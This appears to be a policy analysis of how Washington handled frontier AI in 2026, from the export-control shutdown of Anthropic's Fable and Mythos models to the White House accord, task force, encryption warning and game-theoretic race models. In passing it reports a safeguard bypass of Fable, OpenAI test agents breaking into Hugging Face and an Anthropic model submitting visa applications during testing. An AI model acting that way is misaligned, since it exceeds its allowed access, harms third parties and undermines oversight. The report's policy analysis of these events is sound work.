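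The government has not published evidence to the contrary. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an official assessment of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. But Anthropic says CAISI tested both the original safeguards and the improved ones and found them "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic gives no date for that judgement, so CAISI may have reached it only after the shutdown, but the two accounts are still hard to reconcile.

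### How access returned

Access returned in stages after two weeks of talks.

- **13 to 16 June:** Amodei telephoned officials over the weekend, and Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday. Sacks wrote that the problem "should be easily resolved". By Tuesday the talks had stalled.
- **18 June:** Members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department with questions about its new use of export controls, according to Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).
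- **23 June:** A company that used Fable and had employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.
- **26 June:** Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to an approved list of organisations and to its own foreign staff. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable stayed offline.
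- **30 June:** The government lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable to the public the next day.

In the letter of 26 June, which Axios obtained, Lutnick reserves the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time" (*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). After the controls ended, Anthropic still coordinated with the government over which other partners could have Mythos 5.

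To get Fable back, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to help test them. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of safeguard failures. A bypass would score low on this scale if it gave users only what they could already get from weaker models. Anthropic had argued that this was true of the bypass that caused the shutdown.

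Lutnick announced that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Four weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any intent to require approval.

### A precedent or a mistake?

The directive shows that the US government can take a released model off the market within hours if it runs on an American company's servers. The government could not have done this to R1, because people who had downloaded it could run their own copies. The directive paused only release, so Anthropic could still train new models, and its older ones stayed available. Foreign researchers at Anthropic lost access for two weeks, which may have slowed some work, and Rozenshtein warned that such a ban could exclude the people needed to fix the fault.

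Some observers see a precedent for much greater control. The Cairo Review says the episode may be the "first real test" of an emerging system of soft nationalisation, which it expects to advance more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) warns that any company offering AI over the internet could face similar treatment if the Commerce Department applied its reasoning widely. The law firm says the reasoning could also be read more narrowly, as applying only to dangerous cyber abilities.

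The companies' behaviour supports this view. OpenAI announced its staggered release of GPT-5.6 on the day Mythos 5 partly returned. It had watched a competitor lose its best product for 18 days, so it had good reason to volunteer. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

Others think the directive was a mistake or was motivated by a grudge. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding. Rozenshtein calls it "standardless" and notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it, which made the government look less impartial. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground". Kessler confirmed that no other departments had reviewed the decision, since this kind of letter does not require it. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the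 committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies.

There is strong evidence that the government improvised. A chance remark on a call set the events in motion, the government acted within about a day, and it reversed itself without publicly showing that the danger had been serious. The directive also took Mythos 5 away from vetted organisations that were using it to defend important systems, although the reported fault was in Fable. But an improvised decision can still become a precedent if officials learn that it works and companies change their behaviour to avoid another one, and both had begun to happen by July.

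Trump's stated opposition to regulation was a poor guide to this decision. On 21 May he shelved a voluntary testing scheme because he feared losing America's lead, and 22 days later his administration shut down two of the country's most advanced models. His concern about the lead may better explain why the shutdown was short. While the models were offline, the Commerce Department was already describing its aim as keeping America "the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security", in a statement to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. An order that stopped training for a year would have conflicted with that aim much more than this one, which interrupted sales for less than three weeks.

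## How did Washington respond to the incidents and warnings of July to December 2026?

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies said they wanted to slow down, but President Trump refused to require it. His administration asked companies to regulate themselves, set up a task force and told agencies to replace their encryption faster. None of these measures stopped a company from training or releasing a model.

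### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months earlier while executives pushed for faster testing. If that is right, OpenAI could have warned officials of the risk well before the break-in.

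OpenAI also faces a class action in a California court. The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that the break-in violated a state law on computer access and that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying its agents acted on their own. If they win, every laboratory will have a stronger financial reason to test its models safely, even if Washington does nothing.

On 4 August the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Smaller laboratories were unhappy that the framework stayed private.

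### The call for a slower pace

AI company employees called for slower AI development in a letter of 28 July. In September, Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives", as ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) reports.

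In a long essay published on 12 September, Dario Amodei warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he wanted companies to stop competing for technical supremacy, let outsiders examine their work and slow down together to concentrate on safety. He also wanted democratic governments to agree on common safety standards and negotiate with "authoritarian powers" such as China. He thought it would not be enough for one company to act voluntarily.

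Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed his call, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated that they agreed, although their companies stood to gain if only Anthropic slowed down. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, cited the executives when he urged Congress to slow AI development.

Altman wanted to prevent the technology's capabilities from getting ahead of "alignment and monitoring", meaning making models behave as intended and checking that they do. He said OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements and liked the idea of independent auditors. But he did not think companies had to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. They might need an exemption to agree on a joint slowdown, because competition law can make it risky for rivals to agree to limit what they produce. Each company could still adopt stricter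 safeguards by itself without one.

### Why Trump and Sacks refused

Trump's main reason was competition with China. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters on 13 September, adding that the United States was well ahead. He said he would not play down people's concerns but expected "more good than bad" from the technology. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

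He also distrusted the people asking him to act. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He called the alarm "a hoax" and said robots would not take over the world, in a phone call with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was speaking at a conference. Huang, who sells chips to the companies that wanted to slow down, has also dismissed the risks as overblown.

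Sacks, by then no longer Trump's AI adviser, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", which here would mean using rules to protect established companies from newer ones. He wrote that a company frightened by its own unreleased models should slow down and "stop pretending" it needed anyone's permission. He added that the companies were not being purely altruistic, since they could face enormous product-liability claims if one of their models enabled a damaging cyberattack.

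Trump thought strong regulation would ruin the companies that asked for it, while Sacks thought it would shield them from competitors. Either objection could be true of some set of rules, but hardly both of the same set. Sacks's point about liability had better support, since Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball. But a company's selfish reason for wanting a safety rule doesn't make the rule bad.

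Sacks was also right that no law stopped a company from slowing down, but his reply does not solve the problem Amodei raised, which was that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors.

Vice-President JD Vance was more open to regulation. He said the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to "regulate smartly". But he found it strange that companies were begging for rules, and compared the situation to a Trojan horse. He objected to letting the companies choose the rules, which did not rule out rules written by the government.

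### The companies' own pauses

OpenAI made several pauses of the kind Sacks described. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. In late September, after further trouble with its agents, it said it would pause training of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. *The Wall Street Journal* then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

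Anthropic followed on 30 November with its delay of at least six weeks to pretraining. Amodei called this "very substantial" in such a close race and said the company could extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Anthropic had gone public only two weeks earlier, but investors did not seem alarmed by the delay. Its shares rose by more than 10% that day, according to The Business Times, although they were recovering from a fall the week before.

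A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly obedient system if it was far beyond their understanding. Such a limit would rule out some systems altogether, so it was much more restrictive than a six-week delay, after which a company could still build any system it liked. No company could be confident that its rivals would respect the limit unless somebody checked.

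These pauses stopped more training than anything the US government ordered in 2025 or 2026. They are weak evidence about what a government would do, except that they made it easier for officials to argue that companies would act responsibly without a law. Amodei concluded the opposite and asked that the government be given the power to halt development.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump met the heads of the leading companies and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with them. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which both sell AI services and run large data centres, did not sign.

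Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, describes four layers of checks in the one-page accord. First, companies are to use internal controls to monitor their models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to prevent the models from hacking into other systems. Second, an internal team makes sure that these controls work and fixes any problems. The other two layers are an independent external auditor and a committee of the board.

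The accord covers models after deployment and also during training, which the June order on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models did not cover. If OpenAI had properly followed such an accord, it might have caught its agents before they reached Hugging Face. But the companies hire their own auditors, and the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing".

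He justified relying on the companies by saying that the models are very complex and hard for outsiders to "get into". That is true, but it is also a reason to give inspectors more access and expertise. He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who used AI to do harm. Those agencies could pursue a criminal who misused a model, but an AI agent that escapes during a test may do damage before they know it exists.

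Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the accord as "a start". Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only robust liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks.

The accord had no dates for more than two months. On 3 December officials met the signatories again, and the companies agreed to the deadlines below, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

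| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The first commitment is the most useful because outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor. The second requires only an announcement, and the wording of the last allows a company to miss the date without breaking its promise. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, still describes the accord as "nonbinding".

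Trump also signed two executive orders on the day of the accord. One launched a website with a chatbot to help people find government services. The other directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", except in legal texts. An official warning about "SI" may therefore refer to an existing AI system rather than to superintelligence as researchers use the term.

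### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported. It is a task force of senior officials rather than a new agency. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, with three vice-chairs from the Federal Trade Commission, the Defense Department and the government's personnel office. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and Sacks is an outside participant.

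The White House published few details. UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US* reports that most of what is known comes from a copy of the charter that *The Wall Street Journal* and Politico saw. The group is to study threats to the water supply, energy, transport, farming, financial services and emergency services, and to recommend legal changes. It may consider requiring laboratories to report to the government security breaches, hacks and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Its final report must also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation.

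An incident at Anthropic prompted the task force's first action. A State Department spokesman said that one of the company's models had submitted visa applications during testing. The task force told AI companies to report any such rogue behaviour and correct it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over them. The task force's leaders warned that delayed notification and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", but did not say what the penalty would be. The charter treats a legal duty to report as something to examine, so the demand seems to have had no specific legal basis. After the shutdown of Fable in June, however, companies could not rule out that officials would find another law to use.

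The White House's AI task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force asked the president's council of science advisers to study three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The third is closest to the Hugging Face problem.

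The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and relayed in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, took charge of a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary and one of the vice-chairs, was to build a system for laboratories to give early warning of breaches and other problems. That system could fix the weakness that Intelligence Rising's players and the Hugging Face break-in both exposed, if companies use it before an incident becomes public.

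The charter allows 120 days for the final report, or until about 12 February 2027 if the count runs from the first meeting. If AI progress continues at its recent pace, the systems in use when the report appears will handle tasks about twice as long as systems could when the work began.

Two House Democrats, Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer, questioned whether a task force without backing from Congress would produce any real protection. Politico reported that several influential Republican senators had not known about the plan before Trump announced it. Clayton expects rules to develop through dialogue and has pointed to the way financial regulators manage risk. Unlike the task force, however, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission can punish companies that ignore them.

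### The encryption warning

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November was a different kind of shock, because a model had discovered something new and nobody had been hurt. Much of today's encryption, including the widely used RSA system, relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a useful amount of time. A large enough quantum computer, which would calculate using the physics of very small particles, could solve them, but nobody has built one that large. Post-quantum cryptography prepares for such a machine by using problems that quantum computers should also be unable to solve.

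Two important post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. To break the encryption, an attacker would have to find particular points among an enormous number of possibilities. The standards use "structured" lattices, whose extra regularity makes encryption faster but might give an attacker something to exploit.

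Anthropic's theoretical attack concerns this kind of mathematics. ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026) reports that the company said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, although the attack would need a large quantum computer and a vast amount of computing. According to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan, one of the outside reviewers, said that Anthropic had found no improved attack on the adopted standards and that unstructured lattices now looked more secure.

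On 2 December the NSA warned of a "significant threat" in a press release, but denied an immediate and widespread one in a joint statement with the national cyber director's office and CISA, the federal agency that helps protect civilian networks. The statements are compatible because a threat can be significant without being immediate, and the NSA was writing mainly for people who run national security systems. They need to keep some secrets for decades, so an enemy who copies their encrypted files now and decrypts them in 2040 could still do great harm. An online shop has much less to fear from a customer's order becoming readable by then. But readers who saw only one of the statements could reasonably have drawn opposite conclusions about whether to worry, depending on which one they saw.

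#### What is confirmed and what is rumour

Another phrase in the NSA's press release is harder to explain. PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports that, according to the agency, several unnamed AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some cryptographic systems in current use. Anthropic's result might loosely fit this description, since organisations already use the two lattice standards. The NSA might also have meant unpublished discoveries.

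Rumours that AI had broken ordinary encryption such as RSA predated Anthropic's announcement, and the NSA's wording revived them. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, overstates the evidence, and the article itself says that no AI company has publicly announced such a breakthrough. Tom's Guide's *NSA delivers bombshell warning over ‘significant threat’ to online safety* says that neither Anthropic nor the NSA has revealed exactly what the threats are. That is true of the NSA, but Anthropic published its method.

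Little has been confirmed beyond Anthropic's discovery of a theoretical attack and several companies' private disclosures to the government. Officials say the danger is not immediate, and members of the task force and the companies repeated that assessment on 3 December. The government has not confirmed a practical attack on any encryption in use, but it has not published what the companies told it.

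#### Why agencies should still switch

The NSA was urging people to adopt post-quantum encryption two days after Anthropic cast some doubt on the mathematics behind it. The advice was sensible. Daniele Micciancio, a cryptographer at the University of California San Diego, pointed out that organisations that stopped switching would be left with older methods such as RSA, which a much smaller quantum computer could break. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT recommended combining several kinds of encryption, so that an attacker would have to break all of them.

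According to CBS News, the NSA told operators to list the encryption they use and upgrade it, and to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix quickly. It also stressed that they should be able to switch encryption methods, since equipment bought now may stay in use for many years. Eight large technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the advice.

Much of this work was already under way. From 1 January 2027, new equipment for national security systems must use encryption designed to resist quantum computers. An executive order earlier in 2026 had moved the deadline for the rest of the federal government from 2035 to 2030. As with Sputnik and DeepSeek, the shock added urgency to existing plans. The advice dealt with encryption and did not call for limits on the models that had found the new method.

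### Managed acceleration or tighter control?

The table sorts the government's main acts by the five responses: accelerate, pause, take control, strengthen defences and wait.

| Date in 2026 | Act | Closest response |
|---|---|---|
| August | Meeting with companies on unpublished, voluntary rules | Wait, with some control |
| September | Trump's refusal to order a slowdown | Wait |
| September | White House accord | Wait, with some control |
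| October | Super Intelligence Force and its report | Wait |
| October | Demand that companies report and correct rogue behaviour | Take control |
| December | Advice to replace encryption faster | Strengthen defences |
| December | Deadlines for the accord | Take control, weakly |

One reading is that Washington chose managed acceleration, letting the companies race while it deals with the side effects. Trump's own reasons support this reading, since he set up the task force to make sure that America "continues to lead the World" in the technology. The task force must consider the dangers of overregulation in its report, and Sacks has a role in its work. Crowell & Moring write that the White House "apparently went in the other direction" in September, away from the government scrutiny of new models that it had arranged in June.

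None of the acts in the table sped up AI development, however, so "acceleration" describes what the companies were doing better than what the government did in these months. Most of the government's measures to speed up AI, such as quicker permits for data centres, dated from 2025. Trump did not need to add to them in September, because he could keep development fast by not interfering.

The other reading is that controls are tightening step by step. In June, companies could choose to show the government a model shortly before release. By December, six companies had promised to monitor models during training and hire auditors by a fixed date, and officials were demanding reports of rogue behaviour and considering a law to require them. Each step makes the next easier to justify. If a company breaks its promise to the president to hire an auditor, Congress will find it harder to believe that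 self-policing works.

But controls did not tighten with each shock. The harshest measure of the year, the shutdown of Fable and Mythos, came in June, before the break-in at Hugging Face, and the accord that followed the break-in was much milder. The newer measures cover more companies and more stages of development, but they rely on the companies' consent.

Managed acceleration therefore describes this period better, as long as the term covers the government's growing interest in what the laboratories are doing. Officials asked for more information, more monitoring and better defences, but none of these measures limited how capable a model could become or how quickly a company could build it. The first test of the other reading comes on 31 December, the deadline for the companies to hire their auditors. Penalising a company that missed the deadline would be good evidence that the promises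 were turning into rules.

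## Why might a government accelerate?

When Trump refused to slow AI development in September 2026, his main reason was competition with China. That is one of four common arguments for acceleration. The others are that a country that is ahead can use its lead to work on safety, that a country needs advanced AI to defend itself, and that its economy now depends on AI. Although all four concern what a government should do, they also help predict what it will do, because officials who want to speed up need reasons that a president and a legislature will accept.

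### A rival may gain a decisive lead

A government might accelerate for fear of falling behind a rival, an argument usually made about superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects states with superintelligence to completely dominate those without it. If he is right, a country that came second would be at its rival's mercy, and its government might accept a great deal of risk to avoid that. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the wartime Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

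According to Katzke and Futerman, superintelligence would give its first owner such an advantage only if it increased military power suddenly, because rivals could keep up with a gradual gain. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so that the losing state could no longer threaten to retaliate. Some analysts fear that an AI could do this by locating an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by running a missile defence that stopped every missile.

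*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat methods for a disarming first strike, even if a superintelligence devised them. Other analysts expect spies to wipe out any lead quickly. But a government cannot test either claim in advance, and fear of a disarming strike, even if unfounded, could make states quicker to fire in a crisis.

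Katzke and Futerman accept the premise and turn it against racing. If American superintelligence would put China at America's mercy, China has a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres. They see only three ways for the United States to avoid that danger:

- China does not understand what superintelligence could do, in which case it is not racing and the United States has no need to race either.
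- China does not know how far the American project has got, which would require extraordinary secrecy around enormous data centres.
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning, which means that the race is very close.

They add that a system able to overpower any army would also threaten the country that built it if its developers lost control.

However, one of their own examples shows why a government might race anyway. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they do not. If they consider Chinese domination as bad as human extinction, building it halves the risk of the worst outcome. This reasoning treats the 20% as fixed, but an agreement with China might reduce it.

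### The leader can spend its lead on safety

A government might accelerate now to build a lead that leaves time for safety work later. If American laboratories were a year ahead, they could stop just before the most dangerous stage, spend several months on safety and still finish first.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) supports part of this argument with a simple model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at $1-e$, where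 $e$ measures the enmity between them.

In this model, if all teams know each other's capability, the strongest team wins and sets its safety level at $\Delta/e$, up to a maximum of 1, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the second team and $e$ is the enmity between teams. The winner is therefore safer when its lead is larger. At full enmity ($e=1$), a lead of 0.8 leaves a 20% chance of disaster, but a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90% chance.

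#### More teams and more information

The number of teams also matters in the model. Suppose none of the $n$ teams knows any team's capability, including its own, so each has the same chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it, so it gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But it also adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster in the $1/n$ of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by $\varepsilon/n$. The gain and the loss are equal when $s = \mu/(en)$. Doubling the number of teams therefore halves the safety level, unless capability matters so much that every team chooses complete safety.

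The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to one case, in which enmity is at its maximum and capability can vary twice as much as safety ($\mu=2$).

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

More information usually increases the danger, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, cuts precautions it would otherwise have kept. But when enmity is low and capability matters little to who wins (low $\mu$), it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because only weak teams then cut precautions, and a weak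 team rarely wins against many others.

A capability shock gives everybody new information about who is ahead. In the model, an announcement could make a race more dangerous even if it changed nobody's capabilities. But if the announcement revealed a large gap, the leader could be more careful with less risk of falling behind.

#### When the side that is behind takes risks

In the earlier model, the second team never gambles on a dangerous shortcut to overtake a well-placed leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when a trailing competitor would. In its model, two states gain knowledge of a technology at random times. In each period, a state can wait, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version gives it a better chance of victory but a greater risk of an accident that would harm both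 states. A state that reaches the highest of three knowledge levels can use the technology safely, so both have a reason to wait.

A state that is behind decides whether to wait based on how much it fears losing and how well its existing technology works. If it could accept a rival's victory, or has almost no chance of winning, it waits. If it is hostile and fairly capable, it takes risks, and the leader may then take more risks to end the race sooner. *Safety Not Guaranteed* therefore implies that the shared risk can fall when a frustrated rival catches up.

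This weakens the case for using a lead to gain safety. A lead helps most when it is large enough to make the rival give up. A lead of several months over a hostile country with good laboratories may instead push that country to take greater risks.

Safety research can also backfire in this model. In one example with fairly low enmity, the state that is behind uses its most powerful technology when the chance of disaster is below about 17%, but not when it is slightly higher. Reducing the chance of disaster from 18% to 16% would therefore increase the total risk. The effect disappears once the technology is safe enough, so it is a reason to make large safety improvements rather than small ones.

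A government must also be willing to use its lead to stop and work on safety. No team in Intelligence Rising was willing to do this at its final deployment. Katzke and Futerman add that the lead may not exist when it is needed. If China refrains from attacking an American project only because it expects to win the race, the United States is not far enough ahead to stop.

### A country needs advanced AI to defend itself

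Attackers will probably obtain powerful AI eventually, so defenders want it first. A recent example is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected firms first so that they could repair their software. If a government had stopped all training a year earlier, it would have prevented the danger from that model, but also the repairs. If a foreign laboratory had then built a similar model, American banks and power companies would have faced it with their software unrepaired.

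Defenders mainly need early access to a model and enough time to use it. A bank gains little from a new model that finds 1,000 flaws if its engineers have not yet fixed the previous 1,000. Faster development gives defenders better tools but shortens the time they have to use each one. A government can give defenders earlier access and more time by controlling who receives a model first, without making laboratories work faster.

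*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) takes a similar view of national defence. It proposes that the United States become more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whatever course the technology takes, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace. This strategy suits a government that is unsure how soon very powerful AI will arrive. It does not entirely remove the military argument for accelerating, because countering an enemy's best AI may require AI that is nearly as good.

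Armed forces that adopt AI in a hurry may also make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues warn that automation leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis and that enemies can manipulate AI systems. They worry that a weaker nuclear power might let AI make launch decisions, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating them. Stafford and colleagues describe how an AI adviser could wrongly conclude that an attack is coming and recommend striking first. Even a government that wants its laboratories to move fast therefore has reason to test military AI slowly.

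### Investment and growth depend on AI

The economic argument for acceleration has become much stronger since 2023. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites a 2023 projection of $200 billion in annual private investment in AI. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up 77% from $410 billion. The two figures measure slightly different things, and not all of the $725 billion is for AI, but AI data centres account for most of the growth.

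The increase of about $315 billion is roughly 1% of America's annual output. Some of the money pays for imported equipment or for data centres abroad, so it adds less than that to American growth. A sudden cut would still hurt construction firms, chip companies and power suppliers, and probably share prices. A president would feel those losses within months, while the benefit of a pause might be an accident that never happened. Hopes of future economic gains also discourage a pause. Abraham and colleagues cite another estimate from 2023 that AI could be worth between $17.1 trillion and $25.6 trillion a year worldwide.

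This is a good reason not to shut down data centres, but a weaker reason to train more powerful models quickly. If a government stopped only training, companies could still sell access to their existing models. Countries can also gain from technology that others develop first. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, the second country still receives a positive payoff from adopting the winner's AI. If the benefits come mainly from using AI across the economy, a government could pause frontier development and still help hospitals and factories use existing models.

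Investors are paying for data centres partly because they expect better models. Even a pause limited to training would make some of these projects look like bad investments, and companies would probably cancel them. Economic dependence on AI therefore gives a government more reason to avoid a pause than to accelerate. It also makes a serious AI accident more expensive, because more businesses would have to stop using the systems involved.

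### A worked game

How much these arguments matter depends on what each government expects the other to do. A simple game with invented numbers shows how a capability shock could change a government's choice between pausing and accelerating.

Suppose two states each decide whether to race, by training more capable models as fast as possible, or pause, by ordering a temporary halt to that training. A pause only delays the outcome, so one side still wins eventually. Each state values its own safe win at 1, the other side's safe win at 0.4 and a disaster at 0. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. A state that races alone has a 90% chance.

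| | Before the shock | After the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of disaster if both race, one races, neither races | 10%, 8%, 2% | 50%, 40%, 10% |
| Payoff if both race | 0.63 each | 0.35 each |
| Payoff if one races | 0.865 to the racer, 0.423 to the pauser | 0.564 to the racer, 0.276 to the pauser |
| Payoff if both pause | 0.686 each | 0.63 each |

For example, the lone racer's payoff before the shock is the 92% chance of avoiding disaster multiplied by the average value of the result: $0.92 \times (0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.4) = 0.865$.

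Before the shock, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing yields a payoff of 0.865 rather than 0.686 if the other pauses, and 0.63 rather than 0.423 if the other races. Yet both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, so they face a prisoner's dilemma.

After the shock, a state's best choice depends on what its rival does, which makes this an assurance game. If the rival pauses, pausing yields 0.63 and racing only 0.564. Racing is still better if the rival races, yielding 0.35 compared with 0.276 for pausing alone. But agreement is now much more valuable, because moving from a joint race to a joint pause gains each side 0.28, compared with 0.056 before the shock. A state should pause if it thinks there is at least a 53% chance that its rival will too.

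The result also depends on how much each side fears losing. If a rival's safe win were worth 0.9, perhaps because the rival was an ally, pausing alone after the shock would yield 0.546, more than the 0.475 from a joint race. A state would then have reason to pause whatever the other did. But if the shock also made defeat look worse, so that a rival's safe win was worth only 0.1, racing alone would yield 0.546 and a joint pause only 0.495. The two states would then be back in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the risk of disaster was just as high.

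A shock can push a government toward either pausing or accelerating. If AI agents escape from a laboratory, officials may fear the technology more without fearing China more. A Chinese breakthrough could increase both fears and leave racing as the better choice for each side.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman think that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it sees more than about an 11% chance that the other will. They conclude that inspections could support an agreement even if they were far from perfect. In the invented game above, the threshold was 53%, so this conclusion depends heavily on how much better mutual restraint is than racing.

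*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, calculates how likely a disaster must be before building superintelligence alone stops being worthwhile. It assumes that nothing happens if neither side builds it, and that a lone builder either wins or causes a disaster. If winning is worth $W$ and a disaster is worth $-D$, the threshold is $W/(W+D)$. The threshold is 10% for a leader who thinks a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, and 1% for one who thinks it would be 99 times as bad.

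Abraham and colleagues put more weight on the benefits of being first. In their model, governments are more likely to accelerate when those benefits exceed the risks they perceive. When the risks are greater, governments may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Root (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* by adding risks that build up over time, which could create conditions for cooperation.

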